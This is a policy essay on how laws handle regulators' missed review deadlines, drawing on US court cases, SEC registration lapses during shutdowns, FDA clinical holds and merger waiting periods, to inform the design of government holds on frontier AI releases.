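# When a regulator misses its deadline: default-proceed and default-block rules, and which suits frontier AI release holds

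## What the law can do when a review deadline passes

Companies must submit many activities for government review before starting them, such as selling shares to the public, giving an experimental drug to volunteers or marketing a new chemical. Lawmakers often give the reviewer a fixed number of days to respond, but reviewers often miss the deadline. A deadline lapses when it passes without a decision, and lawmakers can handle a lapse in two basic ways. A default-proceed rule lets the applicant go ahead, while a default-block rule makes the applicant wait until the reviewer decides.

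The same choice arises for frontier AI holds. A hold is a period before the release of a highly capable AI model when a government body may examine the model while the developer waits. The deadline can pass before the government body reaches a decision. Unless the drafters specify whether the developer may then release the model, the developer and the courts will have to guess.

### Day 31

Suppose a company files an application with a reviewer who has 30 days to answer, and by day 31 it has heard nothing. What happens next depends on the law. The effect of a missed deadline ranges roughly from changing very little to deciding the application automatically.

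1. Nothing happens, and the company waits. Lawyers call this a bare deadline: lawmakers set a date and no consequence for missing it. The reviewer has broken a legal duty, but the company still lacks the permission it needs.
2. The company may sue. A judge can order the reviewer to decide, though not to say yes.
3. The delay counts as presumptively unlawful. The company still has to sue, but it starts ahead, because the reviewer must now justify the lateness. Federal time limits on local decisions about cell towers work partly in this way.
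4. The reviewer loses a fee. US chemical regulators, for instance, owe a refund when they run late. The loss falls on the agency and brings the company no closer to starting. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, a guide for members of Congress, describes a harsher relative: one statute withheld part of the budget of certain agency offices until the agency issued an overdue rule.
5. The activity may begin. Here the law has imposed a waiting period, a fixed time after filing during which the applicant may not proceed and the reviewer may object. Once it runs out the bar is gone, although nobody has approved anything. US securities registrations, which take effect after 20 days, are the classic case.
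6. The company has its approval. This is deemed approval (or "deemed granted"): the permit exists as though the reviewer had signed it.
7. The application counts as denied. The company may not start, but it now has a refusal that it can appeal.

A deemed denial treats a missed deadline as a refusal, which gives the applicant a decision to challenge in court. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court distinguished an agency's failure to act from a denial, because an agency that fails to act has not refused anything. *Agency Delay and the Courts* (Gavoor and Platt, 2025) describes a 1943 case in which the grocery chain Safeway had protested to the wartime price administrator, who let the statutory time limits pass. The statute allowed judges to review only what the administrator did, so they could not treat his silence as a ruling against Safeway. At most, on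 a proper showing, they could order him to act.

Deemed approval and an expiring waiting period are both default-proceed rules, but they differ when the reviewer later changes its mind. The 1946 *Administrative Procedure Act*, reproduced by the National Archives, governs how US federal agencies make decisions. Section 558 normally requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to put matters right before it withdraws a licence, unless the holder acted wilfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A company with a deemed approval can argue that it holds a licence, so it has a stronger claim to this protection than a company whose waiting period ran out.

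A lawsuit, a presumption, a lost fee and a deemed denial all leave the company unable to start, so each amounts to a default-block rule with something added. A bare deadline leaves in place whatever held the day before it passed, so a newcomer who needs permission still can't start, but a firm already operating can sometimes carry on as before. This happened in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Consumer groups had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in July 1979 to rule on whether AT&T had earned more than its permitted return the year before. The commission collected comments until the end of 1979 and then did nothing for almost five years. Meanwhile AT&T kept the money, and the judges remarked that the disputed returns had in practice become the accepted ones.

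Congress wrote the same asymmetry into section 558(c). A business that applies in good time to renew a licence for a continuing activity keeps the old licence until the agency makes a final decision. The agency owes a first-time applicant only a decision "within a reasonable time". So a lawmaker who sets a review deadline without barring the activity in the meantime has written a default-proceed rule, perhaps unintentionally.

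### What the default is not

Three other features of a review are easy to mistake for its default. One is the length of the deadline. A 30-day default-proceed rule and a 30-day default-block rule give the reviewer the same amount of time and differ only in what happens if the reviewer hasn't decided by then. Extending the deadline to 90 days makes a lapse less likely under both rules, but it doesn't settle who bears the consequences if the reviewer still misses it.

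The burden of proof is also separate from the rule for missed deadlines. It determines what someone must show for the reviewer to decide one way or the other. For example, the applicant may have to show that the product is safe, or the reviewer may have to show that it is dangerous. That burden applies only while somebody is deciding. Lawmakers can demand strong proof of safety and still let the applicant start on day 31 if nobody has read the proof. They can also put the whole burden on the reviewer and make the applicant wait years while the reviewer tries to meet it.

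A default-proceed rule lets the applicant start once the deadline passes, but lawmakers decide separately whether the reviewer can stop the activity later. A strong stop power makes a default-proceed rule much less drastic where the harm is reversible, but does little where it is not. US courts have spent decades on whether a reviewer keeps its power after the deadline, mostly in cases where Congress set a date but no consequence for missing it.

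### How US courts treat a bare deadline

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986). Congress had directed that the Secretary of Labor "shall" rule on alleged misuse of federal job-training grants within 120 days of a complaint. Auditors questioned a county's spending in late 1978, but the department did not issue its final rulings until 1981. The county argued that the Secretary had by then lost the power to demand repayment of some $373,000. The Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that resolving a whole dispute takes more work than filing a claim and that part of the work lay outside the Secretary's control. Public money was also at stake, and anyone harmed by the delay could sue to force a decision, which the justices thought a much less drastic remedy than ending the agency's power. They noted, however, that some deadlines might bar later action even where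 Congress has not said so.

The Supreme Court took the same approach, by six votes to three, in *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal Co* (2003). A 1992 statute required the Commissioner of Social Security to assign each eligible retired coal worker, before October 1, 1993, to a company that would then pay for the retiree's benefits. The agency made about 10,000 of these assignments late, and several coal companies claimed that they owed nothing for those retirees. The majority accepted that the date was binding, but Justice Souter wrote that missing it "merely raises the real question, which is what the consequence of tardiness should be". When Congress has not specified a consequence, federal courts ordinarily will not impose one, so the date served to prompt the agency to act and the late assignments stood. In *Dolan v. United States* (2010), which concerned a court's deadline rather than an agency's,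 the Supreme Court said that it decides such questions by looking at the deadline's wording, context and purpose. Only a "jurisdictional" deadline ends the power to act, and nobody can waive or extend one.

In both *Brock* and *Barnhart*, the agency acted late against someone who would have preferred that it not act at all. An applicant waiting for permission wants the agency to act, but courts that refuse to add a penalty Congress left out are also unlikely to treat an agency's silence as permission. By this logic, a law that bans starting without approval and sets a review deadline, but states no consequence for missing it, is a default-block rule, and the applicant's remaining option is to sue.

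That lawsuit rests on a provision of the Administrative Procedure Act that directs courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton*, an environmental group sued to make the federal Bureau of Land Management protect land in Utah from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because a plaintiff can use this provision only to force a discrete action that the law requires. A duty to rule on one application by a set date should pass that test easily. But the judge can order the agency only to decide, so an applicant who wins the lawsuit may still be refused. As an example, Justice Scalia cited a statute that gave the FCC six months to write rules on connecting telephone networks. A court could have ordered the FCC to write the rules promptly but could not have dictated their content.

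Lawsuits over agency delay are also hard to win. In the AT&T case, the D.C. Circuit pulled its earlier rulings together into six considerations, which lawyers call the TRAC factors after the lead plaintiff. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason". A timetable from Congress can define what is reasonable. Delay is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation. Judges should weigh what other work would suffer if they moved the matter to the front, and whose interests the delay harms and how badly. They can find a delay unreasonable without finding bad faith. The health consideration favors faster action when an agency is sitting on a safety rule, but when the pending matter is an application to release something dangerous, health may be a reason to let the agency take longer.

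The D.C. Circuit never applied the six factors in the AT&T case. The FCC had promised a staff recommendation by autumn 1981 and another by summer 1984, missed both dates, and then promised again. The court kept jurisdiction over the case, asked the FCC to provide target dates within 30 days, and required a progress report every 60 days after that.

A statutory deadline does not necessarily make a plaintiff's case much easier to win. According to Gavoor and Platt, most federal appeals courts treat a missed deadline as one consideration among several, but the Fourth and Tenth Circuits hold that a judge must order the agency to act once a fixed date has passed. Judges who take the majority view worry that an order moving one applicant to the front of the queue pushes everyone else back, and they think the agency knows its own priorities better than a court does. Judges on the other side answer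 that Congress already set the priority by writing the date, and that the statute provides that a court "shall" compel the overdue action.

Gavoor and Platt counted 103 published appellate opinions on claims of agency delay between 1992 and 2022, and the plaintiff usually lost. Their count leaves out settlements and cases that ended because the agency finally acted, so lawsuits may achieve more than the opinions suggest. Plaintiffs who win usually get a modest remedy, often a timetable. According to a report they cite, written for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, courts have condemned a delay of five months and excused one of ten years.

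Even a persistent plaintiff can wait years for a court to end an agency's delay. The D.C. Circuit (2008) considered a second petition from Core Communications, a telecoms company, for an order forcing the FCC to explain the legal basis of its own rules. The court had sent the matter back to the commission six years earlier, and had dismissed the first petition three years earlier with leave to return if the delay continued. No statutory deadline applied in that case, but a suit over a 30-day review will usually take many times longer than the review itself, so the default written into the statute matters more than the right to sue.

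### Four reasons for a lapse

Missed deadlines are common. The Congressional Research Service, writing about deadlines for issuing regulations, cites several studies in which agencies missed statutory dates much more often than they met them. Outsiders see only that the date has passed without a decision, but what the reviewer knows by then depends heavily on why the deadline was missed.

The most common explanation for a missed deadline is overload. The D.C. Circuit (2003) called the Bureau of Indian Affairs' pace in ruling on petitions for federal tribal recognition "glacial". In August 2001, ten petitions were waiting, six of them for at least five years, and congressional auditors thought the office might need 15 years to clear them all. Gavoor and Platt report that the US immigration service had about 9.5 million pending cases in March 2022, up from 5.7 million at the end of 2019. They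 expected the federal staff cuts of 2025 to lengthen queues across the government. An overloaded reviewer may never have opened the file, so a default-proceed rule can release something that nobody has examined.

When Congress fails to pass a spending bill, the resulting government shutdown forces many federal staff to stop work, which can stall many reviews at once. The review clock keeps running unless lawmakers have provided for tolling, which pauses it. Without tolling, a default-proceed rule clears strong and weak filings alike as their deadlines pass, while a default-block rule holds them all, including those that needed only one more signature.

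A tied vote can happen wherever a commission has an even number of sitting members, as at the US energy regulator. The members have read the file and heard the arguments, but no motion gets a majority and the deadline passes without a decision. This is the only kind of lapse that provides evidence about the merits, since half of the voting members thought the applicant should not go ahead.

Missed deadlines are hardest to deal with when the silence is deliberate. An official may let the date pass because either decision would be unpopular or open to challenge in court. Gavoor and Platt note that new administrations sometimes use delay to stall programmes they dislike. Such silence blocks the project without stated reasons under a default-block rule, and approves it without anyone having to sign under a default-proceed rule. The D.C. Circuit faced something close to a veto by silence in 2013,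 when it ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume work on the licence application for the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site. Then-Judge Kavanaugh wrote that the separation of powers would change significantly if agencies could disregard the law in that way.

A drafter might want a different default for each cause, such as a pause for shutdowns and a deemed denial for tied votes. This is workable for those two causes because both leave a public record. Overload and deliberate silence are much harder to tell apart, as the coal case showed. The Social Security Administration said it missed the deadline because it could not spend anything on the assignments until July 13, 1993, eleven weeks before they were due, and had to research the employment records of about 80,000 coal workers. The companies replied that the agency's acting head had assured Congress, less than a month before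 the deadline, that the work would be done on time. The Supreme Court decided the case without settling which account was right.

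## Securities registrations that take effect after 20 days

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing its business, finances and risks. Section 5 of the *Securities Act of 1933* bars the company from selling the shares until the statement takes effect. Under section 8(a), that happens on the twentieth day after filing, even if no one at the SEC has read the statement.

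The 20-day rule is a plain default-proceed rule, but nearly all issuers (the companies that sell the securities) opt out of it with a sentence on the first page, then wait for the SEC's staff to review the filing. Interest in the automatic date revived when two long government shutdowns, in 2018–19 and 2025, sent the reviewers home.

### From filing to day 20

If a company files a registration statement on March 1, doesn't amend it, and the SEC does nothing, the statement takes effect on March 21. An amendment before that date counts as a new filing and restarts the 20 days, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Transformative Rule Changes To The Registered Offering Process* (2026). A company that corrects a figure on March 15 has to wait until April 4. Issuers usually respond to the SEC staff's comments by amending, which gives the SEC another 20 days each time.

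The SEC can also shorten the wait, which lawyers call acceleration. OpenJurist's *15 USC 77h* lets the Commission choose an earlier date after considering how much the public already knows about the issuer, how easily investors can understand the securities and the rights attached to them, and the public interest. The issuer requests acceleration under SEC Rule 461, and staff normally decide the request on the Commission's behalf.

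Section 8(b) allows the Commission to refuse to let a statement take effect until the issuer fixes material omissions or inaccuracies that are apparent from the document itself. The Commission must notify the issuer within ten days of filing and offer a hearing within ten days after that, so a reviewer has only half of the 20 days to spot the problem.

Under Section 8(d), if the SEC finds at any time that a registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact, it can suspend the statement with a stop order, after notice and the chance of a hearing within 15 days. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §77h*, the SEC can also examine the company's books and question witnesses under oath, and an issuer's failure to cooperate can justify a stop order.

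Section 8 applies a default-proceed rule to an issuer's first filing but a default-block rule to amendments of a statement already in effect. Section 8(c) gives these amendments no automatic date, so they take effect when the Commission decides.

The SEC has acted on the view that a sale is harder to stop once it has begun. Until September 2025, a single commissioner's vote for full Commission review automatically suspended a staff decision to accelerate a registration. The SEC ended the automatic suspension with a notice in the Federal Register (2025), reasoning that issuers, underwriters and exchanges often start trading activity as soon as a registration statement takes effect. The Commission now decides case by case whether the likely harm from poor disclosure justifies the disruption of a suspension. It cited refusal orders and stop orders as remaining safeguards.

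None of these steps amounts to approval of the investment. Under the Act, a registration statement can take effect without the SEC having found it accurate, and the Act forbids anyone to tell buyers otherwise. The 20-day rule is therefore a waiting period that expires, not a deemed approval.

### Why issuers give up the automatic date

The sentence that stops a registration from taking effect automatically after 20 days is called a delaying amendment, and it relies on the rule that an amendment restarts the clock. Under Rule 473, as reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 230.473*, the SEC treats the sentence as an amendment filed on whatever dates are necessary to keep postponing effectiveness. The postponement ends when the SEC sets an effective date, normally because the issuer has asked for acceleration, or when the issuer files a further amendment that invokes section 8(a).

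An applicant can waive a default that favours it, and almost every issuer registering securities does so by filing a delaying amendment. The issuer must then wait for the staff, however long they take, so the waiver turns a default-proceed rule into a default-block rule.

The most practical reason for issuers to avoid relying on the 20-day lapse is the price. In an ordinary initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, the company works with underwriters, the banks that buy the shares and resell them. They publish a price range, spend some days collecting orders from investors, and usually agree the final price the evening before trading starts. Rule 430A allows this by letting the issuer leave the price out of the registration statement, but it covers only statements that the SEC has *declared* effective. An issuer that relied on the lapse had to put a final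 price in the filing and keep it there for 20 days. If the market fell in the meantime, the issuer could try to sell at a price that was now too high, or amend the price and wait another 20 days.

Underwriters and investors dislike that arrangement too. Renaissance Capital (2019), a firm that follows IPOs, noted that investors would be committing to buy shares weeks later. Acceleration lets the issuer choose its timing, which the SEC described in the Federal Register notice as a benefit of the process.

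Issuers also think about lawsuits. Section 11 of the Act lets people who bought the securities sue the issuer, its directors and its underwriters over a material falsehood or omission in the registration statement, generally without proving intent to deceive. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the issuer has no such defence. A staff review does not protect any of them from a lawsuit, but it shows them which passages a sceptical reader finds unclear or incomplete while they can still correct the document. JD Supra's *SEC Shutdown*, written by lawyers, said that an issuer should remove the delaying amendment only if it had already cleared all significant SEC comments.

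As long as its staff are at work, the SEC can take more than 20 days over a difficult filing, because issuers have reason not to insist on the automatic date. An issuer that did would lose acceleration and flexible pricing, and would risk a stop order over any comments it had left unanswered.

### The shutdown of 2018–19

The federal government partly shut down on December 22, 2018, and the SEC closed on December 27, according to Holmes and Fabens (2019), two securities lawyers. JD Supra's *U.S. Government Shutdown Impacts SEC Operations, EDGAR and Other Filings* reported that fewer than 300 of the SEC's roughly 4,400 employees stayed on. The electronic filing system, EDGAR, kept accepting registration statements, but the SEC warned on its website, in *Division of Corporation Finance Actions During Government Shutdown*, that it could not declare any of them effective. Every issuer whose filing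 contained the usual sentence delaying effectiveness was now waiting for SEC staff to return to work.

The biotech company Gossamer Bio filed for its IPO on December 21, the day before the shutdown began (BioSpace, *Gossamer Bio, After a Game of Government Shutdown Roulette, Wins Big*). On January 23 it switched to the 20-day route. Renaissance Capital (2019) reported that Gossamer would offer 14.4 million shares at a fixed price of $16 to raise $230 million. Insiders planned to buy about $100 million of the shares, or 43% of the offering. The company expected to price the offering on February 12 and begin trading a day later.

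New Fortress Energy had planned to sell shares at $17 to $19 that week. According to Renaissance Capital, it filed for the 20-day route on Friday, January 25, with a price of $15. The shutdown ended that afternoon. The price cut gives some idea of how much a company might give up to fix its price in advance, although weak demand could also explain it.

On January 30, Gossamer returned to ordinary review by restoring the delaying amendment, so its January 23 filing would no longer take effect automatically (Gossamer Bio, 2019). On February 7 it announced that it had priced 17.25 million shares at $16, for a total of $276 million, with trading due to start the next day (Gossamer Bio, 2019). The underwriters later used their option to buy more shares, which raised the total to $317.4 million, according to *Gossamer Bio* (2019) by Cooley, the underwriters' law firm. Gossamer sold more shares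 than it had planned in January, at the same price, and priced them five days before the automatic route would have allowed.

Many other issuers also put the delaying amendment back when the SEC reopened, according to *Government Shutdown Blues* (2025), a post on a website for corporate lawyers. Three lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb later searched for every filing from that shutdown with the sentence that invokes the 20-day date. They counted 23 and, to their knowledge, none took effect (Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee, *Taking the Plunge*, 2025). On that evidence, no company completed an offering by the automatic route, and New Fortress Energy must have returned to ordinary review as well.

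Timing explains much of this. The SEC was closed for about 29 days, so an issuer had to file by about January 5 for its statement to take effect before the government reopened. Gossamer waited until January 23, when the shutdown was in its fifth week. Once the staff returned, they could review a statement and act on it before the 20 days ran out. The episode shows that a few companies would threaten to use a dormant default, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens when such a default operates.

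### The shutdown of October and November 2025

The next long closure lasted from October 1 to November 12, 2025. The SEC (2025) told issuers on September 30 that after 5:30 that afternoon it could not act on requests to make registrations effective until it had funding again. Its staff also issued guidance on the 20-day route, which the law firm Ropes & Gray, in Mondaq's *SEC Guidance on Potential Government Shutdown*, called "historically not a path that companies have used". At first the staff kept to the old reading of Rule 430A, so the registration for a traditional IPO could not leave out the price and still take effect automatically after 20 days. The staff also warned that if the SEC reopened within the 20 days, they might ask a company to restore the delaying amendment.

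On October 9 the staff changed their position on pricing. Because they were not available to review or accelerate registrations, they said they would not recommend enforcement action against an issuer that left out the information Rule 430A covers and let its statement take effect automatically. Before then, according to Fenwick's *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown* (2025), an IPO company had to file an amendment with its final price and wait another 20 days. Now it could publish a price range, let the 20 days run while it looked for buyers, and set the price at the end. Skadden (2025), another law firm, told clients the change enabled companies to go ahead with IPOs during the shutdown.

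The staff left some of the old risk in place. Olshan's *SEC Updates Guidance for Issuers to Launch their IPOs* noted that an issuer that had to amend because its price moved materially outside the published range would restart the 20 days. The staff also cautioned companies with unanswered comments to make the necessary changes before removing the delaying amendment. A staff promise not to recommend enforcement does not change the rule or bind investors who sue.

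Securities lawyers had not expected the October 9 decision. Lynn (2025) wrote in *Government Shutdown Registration Statements* that it "was definitely not on my Bingo card for 2025". The exchanges were also willing to cooperate. According to LexBlog, Nasdaq indicated that it would list a company whose registration the SEC had not declared effective if the company had cleared the SEC's comments and met the usual listing standards.

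Wang and colleagues searched the filings made between October 1 and November 6 on Forms S-1 and F-1, the general registration forms for US and foreign issuers. They found 132 filings, covering very different transactions, that included the sentence invoking the 20-day date. That was almost six times as many as in the earlier shutdown, but the vast majority of issuers still kept the delaying amendment.

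| Type of transaction | Filings |
|---|---|
| Resales by existing shareholders of a public company | 51 |
| Traditional IPOs | 30 |
| IPOs of SPACs (shell companies that raise money to buy a business later) | 20 |
| Follow-on sales of new shares by a public company | 10 |
| Direct listings (a company's shares start trading without an underwritten sale) | 2 |
| Equity lines and other unusual transactions | 19 |

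By the time Wang and colleagues published their count on November 11, a number of these statements had taken effect, and several traditional and SPAC IPOs had closed and begun trading. Wang and colleagues described most of the IPO companies as small, often in niche markets and sometimes controlled by one shareholder, with a few larger exceptions. The default had produced no known offering in 2019, but companies were now using it to sell new shares to the public.

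The October 9 guidance removed the need to fix a price three weeks ahead, which probably explains much of the interest from IPO companies. But the 2025 shutdown was also longer, which may account for some of the difference. An issuer that filed on the day of the guidance would reach its automatic date on October 29, two weeks before the government reopened. Resales and follow-on sales made up almost half of the total, and they came from companies that were already public and had less need of help with an opening price.

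The SEC's staff returned on November 13 to a backlog of more than 900 registration statements. *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements* (Morrison, 2025) reproduces the answers the staff gave issuers that day. A company that had invoked the 20-day date did not need to restore the delaying amendment, even if the SEC had reopened before the 20 days were up. A company that wanted to go sooner could restore the amendment and ask for acceleration, much as Gossamer had done. The staff would take up most other filings in the order they arrived, so an issuer that had kept the delaying amendment had to wait its turn.

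The staff let other deadlines pass too. A Form 10, which registers a class of securities without selling any, would still take effect after 60 days. Companies could send shareholders their final voting documents after the normal 10-day period, unless the staff had said before the shutdown that they would review them. On November 17 the staff announced that they would not give their view that season on most of the grounds on which a company can refuse to put a shareholder's proposal to a vote. They cited the backlog and a lack of time and staff, according to National Law Review's *SEC Alters Shareholder Proposal Landscape* (2025).

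### What stood behind the default

The 2025 shutdown is the better test of a default-proceed rule, because this time statements took effect without a decision. But issuers chose whether to use this route, so the filings were not a random sample. Of the 132, 96 were amendments to filings already with the SEC, and Wang and colleagues thought many of those issuers had probably dealt with the staff's first comments before the shutdown began. The IPO companies tended to have made significant progress in review. Resales by companies that are already public are less likely to be reviewed even when the SEC is open. In many cases, then, the statements that took effect were already partway through review or might not have been reviewed anyway.

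The remaining 36 were new filings, and some of them may have reached the market without any review, although the staff could have seen drafts beforehand. A count of filings doesn't show whether investors in any of these offerings did worse than investors in reviewed ones. Finding out would take several years of data on share prices, corrected accounts and lawsuits.

Section 11 liability remained in force while the reviewers were away. The staff reminded issuers that it applies to every registration statement, including one that takes effect automatically after 20 days. Investors can sue without the SEC's help, so a company that skipped the review had reason to check its own document more carefully. This protection works reasonably well because the harm is mostly lost money, which a court can order the company or its underwriters to repay. It is weaker with a very small issuer, which may have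 no money left.

The other was the stop order, which the SEC can use long after the twentieth day. Wang and colleagues warned companies that even after a statement had taken effect, the SEC could send comments, ask for another amendment, or suspend the registration. But SEC staff must find a false statement before the agency can stop the sale, and a shutdown sends most of them home. In the 2018–19 shutdown, the few who remained were kept on for emergencies. The shutdown that caused the lapse also weakened the SEC's power to correct it, and a shutdown during a frontier AI hold would do the same to the regulator's power. A stop order also cannot undo sales already made, though buyers can still sue for their losses.

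### The 2026 proposal to reverse Rule 473

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to make the waiver automatic. Under the change to Rule 473, the SEC would treat every ordinary registration statement as delayed unless the issuer stated on its first page that it would take effect under section 8(a). Issuers would no longer have to write the delaying amendment that nearly all of them now include. If a company forgot to include either statement, its registration would wait for the staff, whereas today it could take effect on day 20 with the staff's comments unanswered.

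The statutory rule would stay the same, since the SEC cannot repeal section 8(a) by regulation. Issuers could still use the 20-day date but would have to ask for it. *Cleary Discusses SEC's Proposed Registered Offering Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a law firm's summary, explains that in another shutdown, a company that wanted to go ahead without the SEC would file an amendment with the new sentence. Because an amendment restarts the clock, the company would then wait 20 days from that filing, as companies did in 2025. The proposal was open to public comment for 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, after which the SEC could adopt, change or drop it.

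## Drug trials and mergers that may begin unless the agency objects

Companies testing new drugs and companies planning mergers routinely rely on the automatic date the law gives them, while nearly all issuers of securities give theirs up. For both drug trials and mergers, the applicant files, waits 30 days, and may go ahead if the agency hasn't objected. If the agency stops a drug trial, the trial can't proceed until the agency allows it, but merging companies that answer the agencies' questions can eventually complete the merger unless a judge forbids it.

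### Thirty days to object to a trial

US law bars companies from shipping a drug across state lines until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for sale. A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people therefore asks for an exemption by filing an investigational new drug application (IND). In it, the company, which the rules call the sponsor, describes its planned trials and supplies earlier evidence such as animal studies.

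Under section 312.40 of the FDA's rules, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an investigational new drug application goes into effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, or sooner if the FDA agrees (Code of Federal Regulations, *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, 2011). A clinical hold is an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. Under the current rules, any other comment from the FDA is only advice and does not stop the sponsor (eCFR, *Investigational New Drug Application*).

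This is a waiting period, not a deemed approval. The sponsor still needs affirmative clearance to market the drug, and may not sell it or promote it as safe or effective. The FDA can also order a hold after the trial has begun, on the same grounds as before it began.

For Phase 1, when people first receive a drug, those grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified researchers, a misleading or incomplete brochure for the researchers, and an IND with too little information to judge the risks. The FDA can also hold a trial of a drug for a life-threatening disease if the sponsor excludes men or women who could have children because of a possible risk to their fertility or offspring. It can hold Phase 2 and 3 trials, the larger ones that follow, on the same grounds or because their design clearly cannot meet their stated aims. FDA's *IND Application Procedures*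 includes the examples of an impurity that might be toxic and a plan to dose every volunteer at once with a drug that could set off an unpredictable acute reaction.

Reviewers can stop a trial because the sponsor has not given them enough information to tell whether it is dangerous. Without this power, they would have to show within 30 days that the trial was dangerous. The sponsor therefore has to supply the evidence, even though the sponsor benefits if the reviewers stay silent.

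The FDA can order a hold by telephone and then has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, its staff must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. When the agency wrote these procedures in 1987, one commenter wanted most holds to take effect only after the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The agency replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that it had designed the procedures for "a regulatory process that gives reviewers little time to decide".

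FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026) describes how the agency's biologics centre, which reviews products such as gene therapies, uses its 30 days. Reviewers aim to send the sponsor their questions by day 21. At least two business days before the deadline, they send a recommendation to the director who decides whether to impose a hold. They must notify the sponsor of a hold by day 30, or by the working day before if day 30 falls on a weekend or holiday.

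An institutional review board, a committee that examines the ethics of research on people, must also approve a new trial, even if the FDA raises no objection. The FDA uses a default-block rule from the start for trials that enrol patients without their consent, which its rules allow in some emergency research. The sponsor must file a separate IND and wait for written authorization. The FDA must decide within 30 days, but if it misses that deadline, the trial still can't begin.

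### After a hold, the sponsor waits

Once the FDA has ordered a hold, the default reverses. Suppose the FDA receives an IND on March 1 and orders a hold by telephone on March 31. It sends its written reasons on April 30, and the sponsor submits a complete answer on May 20. Under section 312.42(e), the FDA must reply within 30 days, by June 19. If it misses that deadline, the sponsor still cannot start, because the rule expressly requires the trial to wait until the FDA lifts the hold.

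The FDA has 30 days to review a proposed trial and, if it imposes a hold, another 30 days to review the sponsor's response. The trial may begin if the agency misses the first deadline, but the hold stays in place if it misses the second. This difference makes sense because a hold means someone at the agency has identified a reason to stop the trial, and a late reply doesn't show that the sponsor has fixed the problem.

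The FDA usually meets its 30-day deadline for answering sponsors' responses to clinical holds. In fiscal year 2024, it answered 263 of 288 on time, or 91%, against a target of 90%, according to the final figures in its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. Under a default-proceed rule, the sponsors who sent the other 25 responses could have started or resumed their trials while the FDA was still deciding whether they had dealt with its concerns. The preliminary on-time rate for 2025 is 89%.

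These figures exclude some of the waiting time. The 30 days begin only when the sponsor submits a complete response, and at the biologics centre FDA staff judge whether it is complete. If they find a gap, they tell the sponsor within 30 days and the hold continues. The FDA can classify an IND as inactive after a year on hold, and can move to terminate it after five years of inactivity.

A sponsor can ask the FDA to reconsider a hold or sue the agency. *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023), from the drug industry publication Pink Sheet, describes a November 2019 lawsuit by the biotech company Regenxbio, alleging that the FDA had ordered holds on its eye treatment without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA removed the hold in January 2020, although the lawsuit may not have been the reason.

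### How often the FDA objects

The best figure for holds within the first 30 days dates from fiscal year 2013. FDA researchers looked at all 1,410 initial INDs that the agency's drug centre received that year and found that it had put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason, ahead of trial design and animal safety data. More than half of the held INDs became active within a year. According to FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?*, an interview about the study, the agency wanted to address concerns among people affected by rare diseases that drug development was too slow. The researchers found no substantive difference between rare and common diseases in how often the FDA ordered holds, or why.

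The biologics centre's hold rate has varied much more. *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024), published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports figures that centre official Christopher Joneckis gave at a conference. The rate fell from 26% in fiscal year 2021 to 22%, then 13%, then 8.4% in the first three quarters of fiscal 2024. These percentages may include holds on trials that had already begun. Joneckis credited earlier meetings with sponsors, staff training and new procedures for ordering holds. If he is right, many of the earlier holds concerned problems that talking with sponsors could have solved.

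Trials of unusual products are harder to start. According to *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management*, about a quarter of the 739 INDs for plant-based products that the FDA received through 2020 were initially on hold or withdrawn.

A trial can be put on hold even when reviewers have found no danger. Peter Marks, then head of the biologics centre, attributed the number of holds on cell and gene therapies partly to inexperienced sponsors and missing information, but also mentioned his staff's workload. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that the agency may start asking questions on day 29, and that some trials never come off hold. He described a suspicion that staff ask questions to buy time because the deadline is so short. The biologics centre aims to send questions by day 21, which would address part of that complaint.

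The FDA's workload makes it plausible that some drug trials begin because reviewers ran out of time. *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* lists 1,960 applications to start human trials (INDs) at the agency's drug centre in 2025, or about eight every working day, and it leaves out some categories. The FDA's report to Congress does not cover first reviews of INDs, so readers can't tell from it how many trials began because reviewers were satisfied and how many because they ran out of time.

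### Mergers and the second request

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR) applies a similar rule to large mergers and acquisitions. The companies notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which both enforce competition law, and wait 30 days before closing the deal. The wait is 15 days for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares, and for certain bankruptcy sales, according to Milbank's *US HSR Filings and Antitrust Merger Review Update* (2025).

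If the agencies do nothing before the waiting period expires, the companies may complete their merger. The law firm Foley & Lardner says in *Navigating HSR Filings During a Government Shutdown* that the large majority of filings raise little or no concern about competition and routinely clear when the period expires. The agencies can also end the wait early if the companies ask, which JD Supra reported could historically save two weeks or more.

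An agency that needs longer can issue a "second request" for documents and data. Cooley's *US Government Shutdown Impact on Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) notes that the agencies typically reserve these requests for deals that may raise substantial concerns. A second request usually extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied, which can take months. A buyer may instead withdraw its filing and submit it again, giving the agencies another 30 days and perhaps avoiding a second request.

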